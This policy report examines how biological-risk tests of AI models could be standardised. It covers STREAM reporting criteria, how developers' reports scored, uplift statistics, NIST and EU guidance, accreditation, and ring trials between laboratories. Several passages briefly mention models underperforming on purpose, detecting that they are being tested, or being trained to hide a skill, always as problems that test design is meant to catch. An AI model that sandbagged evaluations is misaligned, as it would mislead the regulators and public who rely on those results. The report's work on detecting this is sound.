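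Officials could check whether the system worked by sending some models to two testers without telling either about the other. If the testers often reached different conclusions, a developer's result would depend too much on which tester it got.

Officials could also compare ways of choosing testers by having each group look for harmless abilities that another team has hidden in models. Suppose testers whom developers choose and pay find 12 of 20 hidden abilities, while randomly assigned testers find 18 of 20. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time, so officials would need more than 20 trials in each group to be confident that the method of choosing testers mattered.

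Officials should also record what each tester found, what the developer fixed and whether the release changed. If testers regularly reported serious weaknesses and developers released every model on schedule without fixing them, better tests would make little difference.

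## How could the tests be standardised?

Evaluators could agree now on how to report biological tests of AI models, and fairly soon on how to run them. It is too early to adopt one set of tasks or one pass mark, because nobody yet knows how closely different laboratories' results for the same model would match, and scores have so far poorly predicted what people can do at a laboratory bench.

Reporting has progressed furthest. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for how developers describe their chemical and biological benchmarks. Most other parts of a test have only drafts, proposals or voluntary rules:

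| What to standardise | What evaluators would agree on | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | What words such as "novice" and "uplift" mean | Several published sets of terms, which NTI's working group plans to compare |
| Threat models | Who the attacker is, what they have and what they are trying to do | Similar thresholds at the largest developers, with different wording |
| Tasks | Which questions and exercises to set | Shared benchmarks such as the Virology Capabilities Test, which developers run in different versions |
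| Procedure | Model settings, tools, number of attempts and effort spent on elicitation | Draft guidance from NIST and advice from UK AISI |
| Scoring and baseline | How to count refusals, and whom to compare the model with | Separate rules for each benchmark, which developers sometimes change |
| Reporting | What to publish about a test | STREAM, and a general documentation form in the EU |
| Testers' competence | Who is qualified to run the test | The voluntary AEF-1 standard, and accreditation for other kinds of laboratory |
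| Acceptance abroad | When one country relies on another's results | An agreement for chemicals, but apparently none for AI |

Some of these depend on others. For example, two laboratories can't usefully agree on a pass mark for how much a model may help novices if one defines novices as school-leavers and the other as biology graduates.

### What STREAM requires

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. McCaslin and colleagues, who include staff of SecureBio, METR and GovAI, refined them with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society.

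| Group | Criteria | What a developer must report, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The kind of attacker, the scores that would suggest a dangerous capability is present or absent, and a sample question |
| Test construction and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, the answer format and how graders worked |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and computing limits |
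| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, the margin of error, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | Who the human experts were, how they scored and how long they had |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, and any notable disagreement |

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so no more than 23 apply to one test. A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion, half a point for giving only the minimum information, and otherwise nothing. For example, a developer gets half a point for stating the number and qualifications of the experts who took the test, and the full point for also explaining how it recruited them.

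The information must be in the model report itself, so a developer gets no credit for a human score that appears only in somebody else's paper. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include that body's statement in the report. McCaslin and colleagues think outsiders can properly scrutinise a set of tests only if the report satisfies every criterion that applies.

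But STREAM grades how well a test is reported, not the test itself. A developer could earn full marks by describing a bad test thoroughly, so regulators should not treat a high grade as evidence that a model is safe. The first version also leaves out red-teaming and uplift studies. For uplift studies, McCaslin and colleagues refer evaluators to medical standards, including CONSORT, which covers the reporting of clinical trials.

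### How developers scored

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, which predated the standard. They chose OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro because these were among the most detailed.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all left a lot out of their reports. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one of its tests, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result for any test was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. Each report included details that the others lacked, so a developer that copied the best practice on every point would have at least partly met 16 of 23.

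No report met the other seven criteria. None gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete description of the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. The last omission is the most serious for a regulator, because a company that never specifies a worrying score in advance can describe almost any score as reassuring.

Two of the three graders had led the work on STREAM, and they acknowledge that others might grade some items differently, but they let the companies challenge the grades before publication. The results are more than a year old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

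Other developers published much less. In a comparison of seven companies, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) credited Anthropic with more than ten chemical and biological evaluations, reported in great detail, and found none for DeepSeek's R1. A voluntary reporting standard would not require companies that report no tests to start doing so.

A test's format can hide differences between models. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, using a version in which the model picks one correct answer. On SecureBio's recommended version, which is harder because the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI did state which format it used, but SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, and readers had no way to know that the choice affected the comparison.

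Reed and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they added experts' scores to Google DeepMind's six results. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and roughly matched them on the rest. But they point out that the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model did.

### When "fivefold" means two different things

Suppose that two developers each report that their model gave novices "fivefold uplift". The figures are invented:

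| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Success without the model | 0.1% | 10% |
| Success with the model | 0.5% | 50% |
| Ratio | 5 | 5 |
| Extra successes per 1,000 people | 4 | 400 |

Reporting both success rates, not just their ratio, shows the absolute difference between them. CONSORT recommends the same for medical trials, because a drug that halves a tiny risk may help almost nobody.

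A reader also needs the number of participants. If Developer A had 1,000 people in each group, its fivefold uplift would be five successes against one. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

Developer A's result may still be more worrying than Developer B's if A's participants had to complete a whole project and B's only had to finish one easy step. The report therefore has to describe the task, the participants and the time they had. The success rate without a model also limits how high the ratio can go. If 30% of people succeed without one, even a perfect model can't make success five times as likely.

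Now suppose that two laboratories give one model the same 200 questions and report scores of 48% and 60%:

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning setting | High | Max |
| Questions refused | 20 | 20 |
| Correct answers | 96 | 108 |
| Treatment of refusals | Counted as wrong | Left out |
| Reported score | 48% | 60% |
| Score with refusals counted as wrong | 48% | 54% |

The treatment of refusals accounts for half of the 12-point gap. The other six points may come from the reasoning setting, which controls how much work the model does before it answers, or from ordinary variation between runs. To find out, one laboratory should run the test several times at both settings. STREAM would require both laboratories to report computing limits, important scoring rules, the number of runs and how far refusals affected the results.

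Real comparisons have failed for similar reasons. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 refused fewer dangerous requests than GPT-5.4, but it had tested GPT-5.4 with OpenAI's filters on and GPT-5.5 with them off, so it drew no conclusion about how GPT-5.5 would behave after release. The date of testing matters too. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI warned that its figures for older models came from their latest versions and might differ from those published at launch.

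As NTI points out, better reporting can reveal that two laboratories used different settings, but it can't show that two different tests measure the same ability.

### Guidance from NIST, Europe and an international group

NIST has published two relevant voluntary guides as drafts for comment. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, whose second draft came out in January 2025, ranges from predicting how people might misuse a model to monitoring it after release, and has an appendix on chemical and biological misuse. *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, from January 2026, gives more practical advice on choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. This advice applies to any subject, so it would help two laboratories run a biology test the same way, but it doesn't specify which one to run.

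In the EU, testing is compulsory for the most capable general-purpose models, but developers have a lot of freedom over the method. Those that sign the code of practice must complete a standard Model Documentation Form, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The form covers matters such as licences, datasets and technical specifications. GovAI argues that officials still can't easily compare companies' biological evaluations, because the methods, baselines and formats differ. Its October 2026 report on the EU makes nine recommendations and gives priority to five areas:

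- evaluating the versions that developers offer through trusted access
- monitoring models after release, with procedures for escalating and reporting incidents
- reporting how well safeguards work and how well they resist attack
- linking each capability threshold to a named response
- reporting uplift in a standard format

A standard format for reporting uplift would prevent the "fivefold" confusion if it required both success rates. The third area overlaps with the common standard for safeguards that GovAI proposed in June. Some of the recommendations would require the EU's AI Office to issue new guidance or revise the code.

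Neither NIST's guidance nor the EU's code binds laboratories in China. NTI and the Chinese AI safety organisation Concordia AI run a working group that includes evaluators from China, the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States. The group plans to publish a shared template with fields for an evaluation's purpose, the system tested, the procedure, results, assumptions, uncertainty and limitations, and the decision the result should inform. STREAM has no separate field for that decision, though including one would discourage people from using a result for a purpose it can't support.

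The group also plans an exercise in which each participant decides how to respond to the same finding. If participants disagree, the organisers will check whether they interpreted the evidence differently, imagined different attackers or used different decision rules. A template can help with the first two problems, but it can't make governments accept the same level of risk.

NTI's group does not publish its membership, and it will not test or certify models. These limits probably make it easier for Chinese and American evaluators to talk, but they mean somebody else must turn the group's work into binding rules.

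Many of the same people are writing these standards. SecureBio gives the NTI group technical advice, and two of its staff helped write STREAM. SecureBio (2026) announced that it would develop biological evaluations for the EU's AI Office, having already won a contract from CAISI. GovAI belongs to the same EU consortium, and two of its staff also worked on STREAM. This overlap should make European and American tests more alike, but a mistake by a few people could spread to all the tests. Governments should pay biologists who had no part in the work to look for gaps in it.

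### What accreditation would add

An accredited laboratory has shown an independent body that it can carry out particular tests competently. Its accreditation lists those tests and covers no others. Accreditation bodies usually apply an international standard, ISO/IEC 17025. Their assessors visit the laboratory regularly to watch staff at work, inspect equipment and records, and check how the laboratory estimates its margin of error. Laboratories also take proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends identical samples to many laboratories and compares their results.

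Under the plan by Hopkins and colleagues, NIST's National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program would accredit laboratories, starting only once CAISI's standards existed. This is the right order, because assessors can't check whether a laboratory follows an unwritten method. Instead of identical samples, the organiser could send every tester the same model with a hidden harmless ability.

Accreditation would catch careless testers but not bad tests. A laboratory could run a saturated benchmark flawlessly and learn almost nothing about the model.

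### How countries share chemical safety tests

In the 1970s American inspectors discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large testing company, had fabricated safety data on drugs and pesticides. The United States responded with rules called Good Laboratory Practice, which govern how a laboratory plans, records and archives a study. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, then adopted its own version.

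In 1981 the members of the OECD agreed to a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data. If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical according to an OECD test guideline and Good Laboratory Practice, the other members must accept the data. National authorities inspect the laboratories and audit some of their studies. Several countries outside the OECD, including India and Brazil, have joined the system. The OECD estimates that the system saves more than €300 million a year, mostly because companies don't have to repeat tests for each country.

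The agreement covers data but leaves decisions to each government, so two governments can read the same study of a pesticide and one can ban the product while the other allows it. Under a similar agreement on AI, Britain and the United States could share test results but set their own thresholds. Governments are much more likely to accept foreign tests if they keep control of the decision.

### One procedure for people and the environment

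The OECD's guidelines cover human health and the environment. One laboratory might give a new pesticide to rats to study its effects on mammals, while another exposes fish to it for 96 hours. Both laboratories follow the same rules on planning, records and inspection.

Biological tests of AI could have a similar structure. The tester would get access to the model once, record its version and settings, and use the same rules for refusals, repeated runs and margins of error throughout. It would then run two modules:

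| | Human module | Environmental module |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the tasks | Virologists, microbiologists and doctors | Vets, plant pathologists and ecologists |
| Whom to compare the model with | Specialists in human disease | Specialists in animal disease, crop disease and ecology |
| How to measure possible harm | Deaths and illness | Dead livestock, lost harvests and species at risk |

Environmental risk assessment could supply parts of the harm scale. Each module should have its own result, so that reassuring results on human disease can't hide worrying ones on crops.

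Sharing the procedure would make the second module much quicker to run. If arranging access and eliciting the model's best performance together take ten days, and each module takes another five, two separate evaluations would take 30 days and a joint one would take 20.

### Why a model is harder to test than a chemical

An agreement to accept foreign test results would, like a certificate, have to apply to one configuration of a model and expire quickly, because a model can change within weeks. A good study of a chemical such as benzene can remain useful for decades, since the substance is the same in every laboratory and does not change. Changes are less of a problem with open-weight models, because every laboratory can download the same file and keep it.

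Unlike chemicals, AI models can also adapt to a test. The OECD publishes its chemical test methods in full, and a fish toxicity test works just as well after the manufacturer has read the method. But a developer can train an AI model on published questions, and the model may detect that it is being tested.

Chemical regulators also have much better evidence about what a test result means. They still have to extrapolate from rats to people, but they have decades of data to help them. AI evaluators have only a few small studies that link a model's answers to what people can do.

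The rules about records, inspections and accepting data would transfer to AI fairly well. The OECD's long-lasting public test methods would not.

### How much to publish

Comparing two tests requires details about both, some of which could help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum proposed reporting tiers under which the public would normally see the research question, the general method, the main findings and an example question with dangerous details removed. Only trusted experts would see full threat models and in-depth methods. Specific weaknesses in a model would usually stay with the developer and others who need to know, such as a government agency.

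The Forum's advice conflicts with STREAM over elicitation. STREAM gives full credit only for a very detailed account, while the Forum would keep most of the detail among trusted experts. The Forum reports that many of the experts it consulted wanted more disclosure, but there was no consensus. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the settings, tools and hours of work, and have an accredited tester confirm the rest.

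Developers should have to publish more about a result if they want to use it to show that a model is safe. Some experts whom the Frontier Model Forum consulted argued for greater openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a capability. Such a claim, if true, gives attackers little to use, and outsiders need the details to check it.

### Training to the test and fixing it too soon

If every developer had to use the same public test questions, any of them could train a model to fail or refuse those questions, just as they could with leaked ones.

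*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for the EU to identify highly capable models, including measures against strategic underperformance. An expert group would oversee the choice of benchmarks, and officials would update the method every six months.

Changing the questions makes it harder to compare scores over time, but evaluators can correct for this by running an old model on each new set. If a stored open-weight model scored 50% on last year's questions and scores 44% on this year's, the new questions are about six points harder for that model. Evaluators should use several old models of different strengths, because the difficulty may increase more for a weak model than for a strong one.

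An early standard can also lock in a bad method. If regulators had adopted the easier version of the virology test in spring 2025, they would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1. Companies would have built their procedures around that version, and developers that passed it would have had a reason to oppose a harder one.

But waiting for a perfect test would leave every developer to choose its own. Regulators can avoid both problems by standardising different parts of the tests at different times. They could require STREAM-style reporting now, because readers can at least see a test's weaknesses if the report explains how it was done. They could then adopt a common procedure with a version number and a review every six months. They should set tasks and pass marks only after several laboratories have tried them.

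### Comparing laboratories before adopting a standard

Chemists often check a new method with a ring trial, in which several laboratories test identical samples without knowing one another's results. Evaluators could do the same with AI by having eight laboratories each run the proposed test five times on four stored models: a weak one, a strong one, a copy of the weak one with an extra harmless laboratory skill, and a copy of the strong one trained to hide a skill it has. The laboratories should not know which model is which.

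The organisers would first measure how much the scores vary. Let *w* be the standard deviation of repeated runs in one laboratory, and *b* the standard deviation between laboratories. For 95% of pairs of single results from different laboratories, the gap should be smaller than about

2.8 × √(*w*² + *b*²)

The 2.8 is 1.96, the usual figure for 95% of a normal distribution, multiplied by √2 because both results vary. Suppose that *w* is 1 percentage point:

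| Procedure | Variation between laboratories (*b*) | Largest gap to expect in 95% of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Each laboratory chooses its own settings | 6 points | 17 points |
| All use one written procedure | 1.5 points | 5 points |

If laboratories' results can differ by 17 points, a model could score 42% in one laboratory and 58% in another even if neither made a mistake. A pass mark of 50% would then be unfair to developers and useless to the public. A gap of 5 points would be tolerable if regulators required a second test for any model that scored within 5 points of the pass mark.

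Agreement between the laboratories is not enough, because all eight could miss the same hidden skill. The test should rank the weak and strong models correctly, detect the added skill and identify the model that is performing below its ability. The organisers should repeat the trial with new private questions. If the gaps between the models' scores change a lot, the original questions were probably unrepresentative or had leaked.

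Even then, regulators should not set a pass mark until a laboratory trial has shown that the scores predict who succeeds at the bench.

NTI's group could help design a ring trial that includes Chinese laboratories. Its rules bar members from exchanging private questions or results, but let it outline studies that each organisation carries out on its own. The laboratories could start with an open-weight model and published questions about harmless organisms. This would show whether evaluators in Beijing, Brussels, London and Washington can follow the same instructions and get the same score, though it would not measure how dangerous the model is.
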